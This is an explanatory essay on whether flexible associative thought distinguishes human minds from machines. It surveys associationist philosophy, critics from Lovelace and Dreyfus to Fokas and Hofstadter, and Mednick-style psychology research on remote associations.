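# Does flexible associative thought set human minds apart from machine learning?

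## What is flexible associative thought?

Flexible associative thought is the ability to move from one idea to another that seems to have little to do with it, and to change direction when the first line of thinking fails. People do this in ordinary conversation, often without noticing. Thomas Hobbes gave an example in *Leviathan* (1651). During a conversation about the English civil war, someone asked what a Roman penny was worth. The question seemed irrelevant, but Hobbes could work out what had led to it. The speaker had gone from the war to the king being handed over to his enemies, then to Christ being handed over to his, then to the thirty pence paid for that betrayal, and then to the value of the coin.

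Some writers hold that machines lack flexible associative thought and cannot acquire it, and therefore cannot surpass human intelligence. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the term means, and writers on both sides use it loosely.

### Association and flexibility

An association is a learned link by which one idea, word or memory brings another to mind. Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* (2025), give the example of salt and pepper, where thinking of one causes a person to think of the other without any rule in between. An association is not a belief, so someone can associate green with toucans without thinking that any toucan is green. Having a reason to drop an association does not break it either, so an offer of $50,000 would not stop someone from associating salt with pepper.

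Associative thought moves from one idea to another along links between them, without following an explicit rule. It differs from inference. From "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", a person infers that the match is off. The same step would work whatever the sentences were about, because it depends only on their form. An associative step, by contrast, depends on the content of the ideas and on the thinker's history. Mandelbaum and Millière imagine somebody who goes from the thought that a coffee shop is cold to the thought that Russia should annex Idaho, perhaps only because Idaho reminds them of cold.

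A remote association is a link between ideas that rarely occur together, such as a civil war and a Roman coin. Hobbes's example shows that such a link can be made of several short, ordinary steps. An observer who hears only the final question cannot tell whether the speaker made one long jump or four short ones. The step from the king to Christ is also an analogy, meaning that it carries a pattern of relations (someone hands a ruler over to his enemies) from one situation to another with different parts.

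Flexibility is the ability to go beyond the usual associations and to change approach when the situation requires it, though psychologists have no agreed definition. The review *Measuring cognitive flexibility* (2024) lists four conceptions in use: an ability, a property of mental states, a personality trait, and an outcome of divergent thinking, which is the production of many different answers to an open question. *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct* (2024) attributes part of the confusion to researchers' tendency to define flexibility by whatever their task measures. In one common task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a person sorts cards by a rule that the examiner changes without warning. To do well, the person has to drop a rule that had been working. This ability to drop an earlier approach matters most for the argument about machines, because even a rich store of associations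 does not provide it.

A system can have association without flexibility. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell that had accompanied food, which is almost pure association and involves no change of approach. People can be inflexible in the same way. Someone who fell ill after eating poisoned lutefisk may know that the poison was to blame and still feel sick at the smell of the fish. Flexibility without association is also possible, at least in a narrow sense. A route planner that meets a closed road and computes another route has changed its approach without needing any learned links.

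*Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* (Luchini, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes free association, where people give the first word that comes to mind, from goal-directed association, where they deliberately look for an unusual one. The two usually work together in human thinking. Students in the study saw nouns such as "pencil" and had to supply verbs, with "shade" as an example of a creative answer. The deliberate answers were more distant in meaning from the noun and took longer, averaging 4.7 seconds against 3.5. We would expect this delay if people first had to pass over the obvious verb, though timing alone cannot prove that they do.

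### A short history of the idea

Aristotle, in a brief discussion of memory, described how people hunt for a forgotten thing by starting from something similar to it, contrary to it or next to it. Hobbes studied the sequence of thoughts as a subject in its own right, and John Locke gave the "association of ideas" its name in 1700. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, Locke treated associations that come from chance or custom as the root of madness, and David Hume was arguably the first to explain thought in general by association. Hume named resemblance, closeness in time or place, and cause and effect as the three relations that lead the mind from one idea to the next. In 1749 the physician David Hartley kept only closeness and added a physical mechanism, tiny vibrations in the nerves. Behaviourist psychologists of the early twentieth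 century replaced ideas with stimuli and responses but kept the links between them. In 1951 Marvin Minsky, in close consultation with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, built an early learning machine with forty artificial synapses that simulated rats learning a maze. Theories of thought as rule-governed computation then pushed association to the margins of cognitive psychology, but the success of neural networks has revived it. Sartori and Orrù (2023), in *Language models and psychological sciences*, call language models the resurrection of associative theories of cognition. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, an unpublished draft, defends a more modest view: the success of these systems supports associationism about how learning works but leaves other questions open.

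### How a language model works

A neural network is a large collection of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text.

Training repeats one procedure a huge number of times. The network receives the beginning of a passage, such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program then compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct word. If the network gave "dog" 99 per cent, the error is about 0.01; if it gave "dog" 1 per cent, the error is about 4.6. The program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight a little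 in that direction. Engineers call this gradient descent. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Companies usually then have people compare the model's answers, and adjust the weights further towards the kind of answer those people prefer.

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, which in ordinary use stay fixed once training ends. The context window is the text the model can use while it produces an answer: the user's question, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has written so far. A fact in the context window is available for that answer but does not change the weights. When a model connects two ideas, the link may therefore already be in its weights, or the model may have to draw it between items that first appear in the context window.

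A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step stays in the context window, so later steps can build on it or abandon it. This matters for flexibility because a reasoning model can try an approach, write down that it has failed and begin again, whereas a model that answers at once has little chance to recover from a poor start. Experiments can test whether a reasoning model begins again when it should.

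Rothschild distinguishes how a model is trained from how the trained model works through a problem. Training is slow, gradual and driven by error, much like the learning that associationists described. The trained model works through a problem quickly, in a way he thinks resembles reasoning more than conditioning. He concludes that associationist training produces something that "is not itself associationist". The distinction is sound, but his evidence for the conclusion is mostly the models' behaviour, which can look like reasoning for more than one reason. The distinction does rule out the common inference that a system that learned by association can only associate.

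### Praise and complaint in one word

People use "associative" both to praise human thought and to belittle machines. In his 1945 essay *As We May Think*, the engineer Vannevar Bush contrasted the filing systems of his day, which made a searcher work down from class to subclass, with the human mind, which "operates by association" and jumps from one item to the next. He thought machines might imitate this in part and even beat the mind at keeping records permanent and clear, but he did not expect them to equal its speed and flexibility in following a trail of associations. The mathematician Athanassios Fokas shows the same admiration for human thought when he complains, according to SciTechDaily's *Can Artificial Intelligence Think Like a Human*, that AI cannot connect very different topics through metaphor and imagination.

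The opposite complaint is that machines only associate. On this view, a language model has learned which words tend to occur together but doesn't understand what they mean. The serious argument behind this view is that a mind can reliably associate "birds" with "fly" without having the thought that birds fly. Likewise, links among "Audrey", "wronged" and "Max" don't specify who wronged whom. If a network could only form links of this kind, it could not think even simple thoughts, let alone original ones.

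Scholars disagree about how far the objection applies to current networks. Mandelbaum and Millière cite 2023 work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, in which networks trained on many related tasks correctly interpreted new combinations of familiar elements. This result counts against the old assumption that networks cannot generalise systematically. However, it does not show that they generalise as people do, and the training was designed to develop this skill.

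The two complaints cannot both be true if "associative" means the same thing in each. If it means having learned links between ideas, then anyone who says that machines do nothing but associate has granted that they have what Bush admired. If it means finding a distant connection that turns out to be apt, then saying that machines do nothing but associate would be praise. A critic can consistently make both complaints only by using the word in two senses, arguing that machines have plenty of links but can't reach past the likely ones to pick the one that fits. That position is respectable, but it is a claim about flexibility, so evidence about whether machines associate will not settle it.

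### The argument in four steps

Stated fully, the case against machines runs as follows.

1. Human thought is associative and flexible in some specific sense.
2. Present machines lack this.
3. Machines cannot acquire it.
4. Without it, machines cannot surpass people.

The claim that human thought is flexible and associative is safe in a loose sense, but more precise versions are open to challenge. If the various tests of flexibility measured unrelated skills, there would be no single ability for machines to lack. If most people seldom went beyond the usual associations, machines would have to be compared with the best human thinkers or with people at their best moments, and the claim would no longer describe human minds in general.

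Machines that matched people in finding remote associations, drawing analogies and switching approach would be evidence against the claim that present machines lack flexible associative thought. The test material has to be new to the machine, since a model that met a puzzle and its solution in training may only be recalling them. A machine's discovery that depended on joining two distant fields would be stronger evidence than any test score. Failures support the claim if they persist in current systems and are not caused by something incidental, such as a picture puzzle being badly converted into text.

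The claim that machines cannot acquire flexible associative thought is much stronger than the claim that they lack it, and no list of present failures can establish the stronger claim. It needs a reason why something about machines or their training permanently blocks the ability. A machine that overcame the supposed obstacle would be evidence against it, as would steady gains on tasks where earlier machines failed. The record of such reasons is not encouraging. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example, and judges that this is no longer plausible. But one failed prediction does not refute the next, and Rothschild also notes that general-purpose deep networks, without specially built support, do not recover Newton's laws from observations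 of objects that obey them.

The least defended assumption is that machines need this ability to surpass people. It would be false if machines outperformed people at work that seems to require associative thought by using other means, such as speed, memory or a very large number of attempts. It also depends on what "surpass" means. In *Can artificial intelligence reach human thought?*, Fokas objects that defining intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals" suits machines and misses the essence of human thought. He may be right about the essence, but if surpassing people means achieving more than they do, a machine could surpass them without having that essence.

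The conclusion follows only if "flexible associative thought" means the same thing in all four steps, and its meaning can easily shift. If it means whatever human brains and bodies do when they move between ideas, machines lack it by definition, but we then have no reason to think they need it. If it means producing apt and unexpected ideas, it plausibly matters a great deal, and we would have to test whether machines can do it.

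The same drift turns "machines do it differently" into "machines cannot do it". In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind had built to play the board game Go, faced the champion Lee Sedol. Its thirty-seventh move in one game was one that no human player would have considered. The move proved decisive, and professionals have since improved their play by studying such programs. Mandelbaum and Millière caution that AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, so its originality came largely from exploring a vast number of positions inside a specialised model of Go. A person would have found the move in some other way. That difference did not affect the game, but it would matter if someone wanted the program to carry an idea from Go into another field, because its search works only on Go positions. A sceptic who points to a difference in method therefore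 still has to show a task on which the machine's method fails and the human one succeeds.

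## Why have people said machines cannot think this way?

Critics have given several reasons for saying that machines lack flexible associative thought, and even if sound, these reasons would support different conclusions. Some show only that the machines of a certain period could not think this way, and others count only against one way of building machines. To show that machines will never think this way, a critic needs a reason that applies to every machine anyone could build.

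### Machines only do what they are told

The oldest reason comes from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The strongest form of this objection is that a machine's instructions determine everything it will produce, so any originality belongs to the person who wrote them. On this view, if a program linked a civil war to a Roman coin, the link would be either the programmer's idea or an accident.

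Lovelace herself claimed less than this. She warned readers not to exaggerate one machine's powers, and in the same passage she expected that preparing known truths for the engine would lead to a new understanding of them.

Alan Turing gave the classic reply to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that she had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but argued that this does not show that no machine could. He added that the engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can be original, the Analytical Engine could be too.

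Turing then answered two other versions of the objection. Some said a machine can never do anything really new, and he replied that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught. Another version was that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said machines often surprised him, usually because he had guessed what they would do without working it out. He thought the critics assumed that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

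Arthur Samuel's experience supports Turing on surprise, because he wrote a checkers program that later beat him. Samuel still maintained that machines do only what people instruct them to do. The philosopher Michael Scriven replied that designers give a computer its new strategies only in the sense that parents give their children whatever ideas the children later come up with. But surprise is an easy test to pass, because a pair of dice can surprise us too. We admire Hobbes's speaker because the distant idea turned out to fit.

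A less famous passage in Turing's paper comes closer to associative thought. He compared a mind to a pile of nuclear fuel, and an idea to a neutron entering it. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, while in a large enough one it keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. If the average is one half, a single idea leads to a chain of about two ideas, including the first. If it is nine tenths, the chain averages ten. Above one, the chain can grow without limit, and Turing thought a few people could build a whole theory from one suggestion this way. He asked whether a machine could do the same but did not claim to have shown that it could. The comparison also leaves out quality, since a mind could produce endless useless ideas.

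Turing's more practical suggestion was to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. He noted that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine, which made Lovelace's principle look strange. Present language models fit his description fairly well, since engineers write the training procedure but nobody writes the weights. Lovelace's remark was therefore right about the engine she described, but wrong as a permanent limit on machines. A critic can still say that the originality in a model's answers belongs to the people who wrote its training text. That is a separate objection, which only tests on new material can settle.

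### What Dreyfus thought rules would miss

Turing also considered the argument that a person can't be a machine because no list of rules tells a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. He replied that this confuses rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, which describe how their bodies work. Someone can live without a complete set of rules of conduct and still have a brain that obeys physical laws.

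In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a stronger version of the argument by examining actual programs. He compared the records they left with reports from people who thought aloud while solving similar problems. One chess player first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves one at a time, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Researchers estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, too few for him to have found the rook by checking every piece. By contrast, MacHack, a chess program of the time, once spent fifteen minutes of a tournament game considering 26,000 alternatives.

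Dreyfus argued that people rely on fringe consciousness, an idea he took from William James. We are dimly aware of many things we aren't attending to, such as a clock whose ticking we notice only when it stops. In chess, he argued, cues from the whole board stay at the edge of the player's awareness and together make one area look promising. He doubted that the player had instead counted out thousands of moves unconsciously, as a defender of the programs might say. If so, he asked, why would the player switch to slow conscious counting rather than let this fast and accurate process run until it found the best move? He admitted that this was not a proof, but he thought it put the burden of proof on the other side.

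Dreyfus made a similar argument about language. "Stay near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or "keep within a mile" when one astronaut says it to another on the moon. People use the situation to narrow the meaning only as far as they need, an ability Dreyfus called ambiguity tolerance. A program of the 1960s needed explicit criteria for choosing a meaning. Dreyfus thought that strict rules could not supply them, because our use of language, though precise, does not follow strict rules.

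Dreyfus's best example concerns problem solving. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon gave a program a method for planning proofs in logic. The program ignored the minor details, solved the simplified problem, and used that solution as a guide to the original. This required sorting twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers did this themselves before the program ran, so they had already done the part that required insight, which was seeing what matters in a problem.

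The mathematician Seymour Papert had already attacked an earlier version of the case in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He wrote that Dreyfus could not imagine how an algorithm might do something and took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. The objection is fair against any claim of impossibility, and chess later supported it. Dreyfus may well have been right that people play chess differently, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through an enormous number of possible moves.

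### Does the argument survive machine learning?

Dreyfus knew his opponents would appeal to learning, but he thought this evaded the problem. Suppose a teacher points at a table and says "brown" to a child. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Dreyfus observed that the child could take the word to name the colour, the shape, the size or the object. The child gets it right because teacher and child already share activities and interests. Learning from experience requires some sense of which parts of the experience matter, so learning cannot be the original source of that sense.

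Dreyfus was equally unimpressed by the one program he thought had learned successfully. Edward Feigenbaum's EPAM simulated people memorising pairs of nonsense syllables such as DAX and JIR. Dreyfus compared this to a conditioned reflex, in which one item comes to call up another without any understanding. In this report's terms, EPAM's learning was associative but not flexible.

Dreyfus's argument against written rules has held up well. Nobody produced a set of rules that captured how people use context, and researchers made most of their progress on language after they stopped trying to write one. His argument against learning now looks much weaker. Training text has no labels showing which words matter, but a language model learns which ones help because attending to the wrong ones leads to worse predictions. This is enough for it to interpret "stay near me" differently in a story about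 a crowd and a story about the moon. Machine translation, which Dreyfus thought was getting further out of reach, became an everyday product.

Dreyfus's worry about telling the essential from the inessential survives in a weaker form, because a network can learn the wrong cues. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) describes a test in which a system reads an argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote, and chooses which of two statements fits it. BERT, an early language model, scored almost as well as people. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" in the statements helped to give away the answer. When they removed these clues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. It had learned cues that improved its score but had little to do with the argument. Better data and harder tests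 can reduce this problem, whereas Dreyfus expected a machine to have no way of finding relevant features at all.

Dreyfus's own conclusion is less clear than his titles suggest. In the 1960s he allowed that progress might come from an entirely different sort of computer, for which the brain was the only existing model. An abstract of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, says that computers will never replicate human intuition. It also says that Dreyfus did not consider AI fundamentally impossible, but thought it would need a body and a society more or less like ours. A later critic, Sharkey, complains in *Dreyfus on AI* that he was too receptive to neural networks. Dreyfus's arguments about rules support the conclusion that machines cannot think this way by following rules. Requiring a body and a society would rule out more kinds of machine, but that requirement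 needs separate support, because systems without either have since done several of the things he thought depended on them.

### Relevance and explanation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the problem of relevance its most general form in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Any belief can turn out to bear on any other. News that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive. The importance of the news depends on what else you believe and intend, which the sentence about the wind doesn't reveal. Classical computation, however, responds to the form of symbols, much as the inference about the rained-off match in the last section depended only on the form of the sentences. A classical program must therefore either check each new fact against everything it has stored, which takes far too long, or use a shortcut to select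 the relevant beliefs, and deciding whether a shortcut suits the case is another judgement of relevance.

One reply is that people do not solve this problem perfectly either. They regularly fail to connect two things they know, and notice the connection only later. A theory of human thought therefore has to explain a fairly good sense of relevance with frequent lapses, which is easier than explaining a perfect one. The other reply is that what a neural network has learned is spread across its weights, and a great many of them take part in every prediction, so distant knowledge can influence an answer without the network having to search through a list of beliefs. Experiments are needed to find out whether the right knowledge has enough influence.

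Fodor did not expect networks to rescue the theory. He and Zenon Pylyshyn had earlier argued that networks could not explain how someone who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. But his argument about relevance depends on features of classical programs, and he never doubted that human brains, which are physical systems, somehow judge what is relevant. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that classical programs cannot do this, and current systems use a different method.

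Erik Larson made a more recent version of the argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He followed the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing inference into three kinds. Deduction is working out what must follow from the premises, induction is generalising from many cases, and abduction is guessing an explanation for something puzzling. If the street is wet, for example, it may have rained, a water main may have burst, or a film crew may have been at work. Larson argued that older AI mechanised deduction and machine learning mechanised induction, but that nobody knows how to mechanise abduction. He thought more data would not help, because the explanation we want might never have appeared in the data.

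Part of this is too strong. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), by the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, cites work on abduction in AI that goes back to 1993, though choosing the best of several listed explanations is easier than inventing one. Language models now routinely suggest explanations for wet streets and failing software. Larson could answer that people have already written down explanations of this kind many times. But a system that learned by induction is not necessarily limited to induction, just as one that learned by association is not necessarily limited to associating. Larson's argument is strongest for explanations no one has thought of yet. He presented it as a reason to look for a new idea, not as a proof that none exists, so it too rules out only this method.

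### Body, feeling and the unconscious

The mathematician Fokas, who complained that AI cannot connect very different topics, considers remote association the essence of creativity. He measures a creative achievement by its distance from the vague idea that began it. Picasso painted *Olga in an Armchair* with the definite goal of depicting Olga Khokhlova, but *Guernica* grew out of a vague wish to respond to the atrocities of the Spanish civil war. In his own work, Fokas found a new identity for the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, while following a loose idea of placing the function in a larger framework. He argues that such connections form mostly outside consciousness, which makes them much harder to program. He says they also depend on a deep understanding of the things connected, whereas a computer may relate "king" and "queen" to "husband" and "wife"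 without knowing what a king is.

A programmer would struggle to write down an unconscious process, but that matters much less if a network can learn the process from examples. Networks learned to recognise faces even though people can't state the rules they use to do it. Fokas partly concedes this when he explains the success of deep learning by its resemblance to the way the brain learns. Vagueness of purpose doesn't separate people from machines very clearly either, since anyone can give a language model a vague request.

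The claim about understanding is harder to assess. Fokas cites poor results on Winograd schemas as evidence. These are pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councillors, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. His source was a report on a 2016 contest. Two of its three authors later wrote, with Vid Kocijan and others, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which reports that systems had passed 90 per cent accuracy by 2019. The test therefore no longer supports Fokas's claim, though the paper does not conclude that machines had acquired common sense.

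Some critics would say that no test score could settle the matter, because a language model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open the possibility that huge systems of statistical correlation could play the role that concepts play in people, or could amount to a different form of understanding. For associative thought, the practical question is narrower: which apt connections can be made only by someone who has felt the relevant sensation? There may be some, perhaps in poetry about pain, but it is harder to see why there would be many in number theory.

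Fokas also lists parts of human biology that AI leaves out. The gut produces 95 per cent of the body's serotonin, a substance that affects mood. The brain's two halves work differently. Glia, the cells that surround and support neurons, also influence how neurons communicate. Fokas puts them at 85 per cent of the brain's cells, though more recent counts come closer to half. These features may be important in a brain, but the list does not show that other systems need them to make remote associations. Fokas accepts that a chip combining silicon with living neurons would force him to revise his analysis extensively. He does not expect AI to replace human thought, but the biological part of his case supports at most the claim that machines cannot think this way using current methods.

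In *The Muse in the Machine* (1994), the computer scientist David Gelernter described thought as running along a spectrum of focus. At high focus, people analyse and keep to the point. As focus falls, towards daydreaming and sleep, one memory calls up another because the two feel alike, even when they have no visible feature in common. The memory of a first day at school might call up that of a winter harbour. Gelernter thought many original analogies arise this way, so a machine with no emotions, and nothing that serves the same function, would never find them.

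This is a good account of why some human associations are so unexpected, but it does not show that feeling is the only way to reach them. Gelernter himself explored how a program might imitate low-focus thought, and he has been much firmer in denying that software could feel anything. The 2025 article *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* also proposes that engineers copy free-flowing thought, using a design modelled on the interaction of three brain networks. One of these is responsible for free-flowing thought, and another helps to refine and structure the resulting ideas. The writer Gwern Branwen has suggested that a language model could "daydream" by pairing stored facts in the background. These are proposals rather than working systems, but they do show that low-focus thought is not obviously beyond engineering. Gelernter's argument supports the claim that software can never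 have the feelings, but it does not rule out software reaching the same associations by another method.

### Is there a mathematical barrier?

Some critics claim to have a proof that machines cannot think this way. Fokas appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose did before him. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* sets out this history. For any consistent formal system F that can express elementary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement G that F cannot prove. The critics argue that a machine that works by F therefore cannot prove G, while a human mathematician can see that G is true.

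The mathematician's advantage is smaller than it looks. G is true if F is consistent, so a person who wants to assert G has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this for a system complicated enough to describe a mind. F can also prove "if F is consistent, then G", so the mathematician has no advantage there. The theorem limits only what a system can prove. It doesn't limit guessing, noticing a resemblance or trying an idea that may be wrong, and associative thought consists mostly of these.

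Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a different mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport, Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, reconstructs it from the 2023 edition; a second edition appeared in 2025. In his reconstruction, they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They also argue that the brain is a complex system and that no such model of a complex system is possible. They conclude that no machine can equal or exceed human intelligence.

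Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are non-ergodic, so averaging their behaviour over time and space loses information, and non-Markovian, so what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation is a reasonable example, since what someone says now may depend on a remark from an hour ago or a quarrel from ten years ago, and the next conversation will not repeat the pattern. They conclude that there is no stable distribution from which to sample adequate training data. If they are right, a machine trained on the past should fail in situations that are really new, which is where people need flexibility.

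Rapaport raises two main objections to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. First, they write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but they don't show that no other type could exist, which they would need to do to conclude "impossible". Second, the specialists they cite on complex systems take the opposite view and call such systems algorithmic.

His other objection is that nobody needs a perfect emulation. Emulating a system means reproducing how it works in detail, while simulating it means only producing the same results from the same inputs. AI needs at most a simulation, and even that need not be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would already be an improvement.

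Turing answered a version of this argument in 1950. He imagined a digital computer imitating a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly variable answers. If asked for the value of pi, the computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving each a suitable probability, and an observer would struggle to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a machine can say something sensible without predicting what a particular person would say next. Landgrebe and Smith want to show that machines can never think this way, but they show at most that machines cannot do so by exactly modelling the brain, a method that builders of language models do not use.

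### Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is an unusual critic, because he regarded human thought as mechanical and still found most AI shallow. He has long argued that analogy is the core of thought, and that people use it to recognise a chair or choose a word as well as to make discoveries. In the 1980s he and Mitchell built a small program, Copycat, to model the process. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved that guess wrong, but he kept his wider view. In 2018 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that Google Translate processed words without understanding the ideas behind them. In 2022 he reported in *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 had given a time when asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel.

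About a year later he told a podcast interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He now expected machines to overtake people, perhaps soon, and found the prospect terrifying. He had always thought that machines could in principle match human intelligence, but had believed that the day was very far off, so he was revising his estimate of when it would happen, not whether it could. He was reacting to the general performance of the new systems, not to any test of analogy, and he said it baffled him that a network passing signals in only one direction could produce what looked like deep thought. His change of mind is therefore good evidence that the systems had exceeded a well-informed critic's expectations, but weak evidence about whether they draw analogies as people do.

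Hofstadter still criticized some of what language models wrote. In July 2023 he published another article in *The Atlantic*, about an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice on why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the essay vague and generic, and said it bore no resemblance to his real reasons.

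## How does associative thought work in people?

Critics who deny that machines can think associatively tend to cite exceptional human achievements, such as finding a new identity for the zeta function or painting *Guernica*. Psychologists have spent more than sixty years studying associative thought in ordinary people, mostly students working from lists of words. They broadly agree that a remote association depends both on which ideas are connected in a person's memory and on how the person searches it. They disagree about which of these makes some people more original than others.

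### Steep and flat hierarchies

Much of this research tests a theory from Sarnoff Mednick's *The associative basis of the creative process* (1962). Mednick defined creative thinking as putting associated elements into new combinations that meet some requirement or are useful. He considered the result more creative the further apart the elements were to begin with.

Mednick named three ways the elements can come together. In serendipity, an accident puts them side by side. In similarity, a resemblance such as a rhyme links them. In mediation, a third idea connects them. Hobbes's speaker relied on mediation, since the betrayal of a ruler connected the English king to Christ.

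Mednick thought people differ in how strongly they favour the obvious association. Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, explain this with the word "table". Someone with a steep hierarchy of associations links "table" very strongly to "chair" and much more weakly to everything else, so "chair" comes at once and little follows. In a flat hierarchy, the link to "chair" is only slightly stronger than the links to "leg" or "food", so less common responses are more likely to come to mind. Mednick predicted that people with flat hierarchies would start more slowly, because no single response dominates, but would keep going for longer and give rarer responses.

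He also devised the Remote Associates Test. Each item consists of three words, and the person has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. One well-known item is "cottage, Swiss, cake".

### How activation spreads

Mednick's hierarchies describe how strong the links are, but not how people get from three words to a fourth. The usual explanation is spreading activation, the theory that activating one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it. The theory began in the 1960s as Ross Quillian's plan for building human knowledge of meanings into a computer program, and Collins and Loftus (1975) developed it in *A spreading-activation theory of semantic processing*.

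The theory treats semantic memory, a person's store of general knowledge and word meanings, as a semantic network in which concepts are points and associations are the lines between them. Reading a word activates its concept, and some of that activation spreads along the lines to neighbouring concepts, weakening as it travels. Activation that reaches the same concept from several starting points adds up.

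The table applies this to "cottage, Swiss, cake", using invented link strengths. Each of the three words starts with an activation of 1, and each link passes on the fraction shown.

| Possible answer | From "cottage" | From "Swiss" | From "cake" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| house | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| chocolate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| birthday | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
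| Alps | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

"Cheese" is not the strongest reply to any of the three words. It wins because it receives something from all of them.

Suppose a second person has the same links but a steeper hierarchy. "Cottage" passes 0.80 to "house" and only 0.10 to "cheese", "Swiss" passes 0.60 to "Alps" and 0.15 to "cheese", and "cake" passes 0.70 to "birthday" and 0.10 to "cheese". The total for "cheese" is now 0.35, well below the totals for "house", "birthday" and "Alps".

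The second person can still solve the item by checking each candidate against the given words. "House" does not go with "Swiss", so it is wrong, and "birthday" and "Alps" are ruled out the same way. If "chocolate" gets 0.15 from each of two words, its total is 0.30, and "cheese" is the next candidate. In *Associative Thinking at the Core of Creativity*, Beaty and Kenett describe how people can reach the same distant idea through either a well-connected memory or good control over a less connected one.

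The best evidence for spreading activation comes from priming, in which people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. "Lion" and "stripes" have little direct connection, but both are closely related to "tiger". Earlier researchers had found that seeing "lion" helped people to read "stripes" aloud, but not to decide whether "stripes" was a real word. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, found that it helped with the second task too. Activation can apparently pass from "lion" to "stripes" through "tiger", even when people don't see the word "tiger".

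Real problem solving is less orderly than the table. Kevin Smith, David Huber and Edward Vul (2013) recorded the guesses people made while working on remote-association items. People usually searched for answers to one of the three words at a time, and each guess influenced the next. They alternated between searching and checking, rather than waiting for activation from all three words to converge on an answer.

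### Do creative people have different networks?

To test Mednick's theory directly, researchers need to map the connections in people's memories. In *Investigating the structure of semantic networks in low and high creative persons*, Kenett, Anaki and Faust (2014) gave 139 Hebrew speakers (average age 23) the Remote Associates Test and several tests of divergent thinking. They used the scores to form a less creative and a more creative group, matched on a reasoning test, with 33 people in each.

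These people then saw 96 concrete nouns, four from each of 24 categories, and had a minute per word to type every association they could think of. Kenett and colleagues connected two words if people gave similar replies to both. "Mum" and "dad", for example, would be closely connected if many people answered both with "family", "home" or "love". The final map for each group included only the strongest connections.

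| Measure | What it describes | Less creative group | More creative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Steps on the shortest route between two words, on average | 4.6 | 3.93 |
| Diameter | Steps between the two words that are furthest apart | 12 | 8 |
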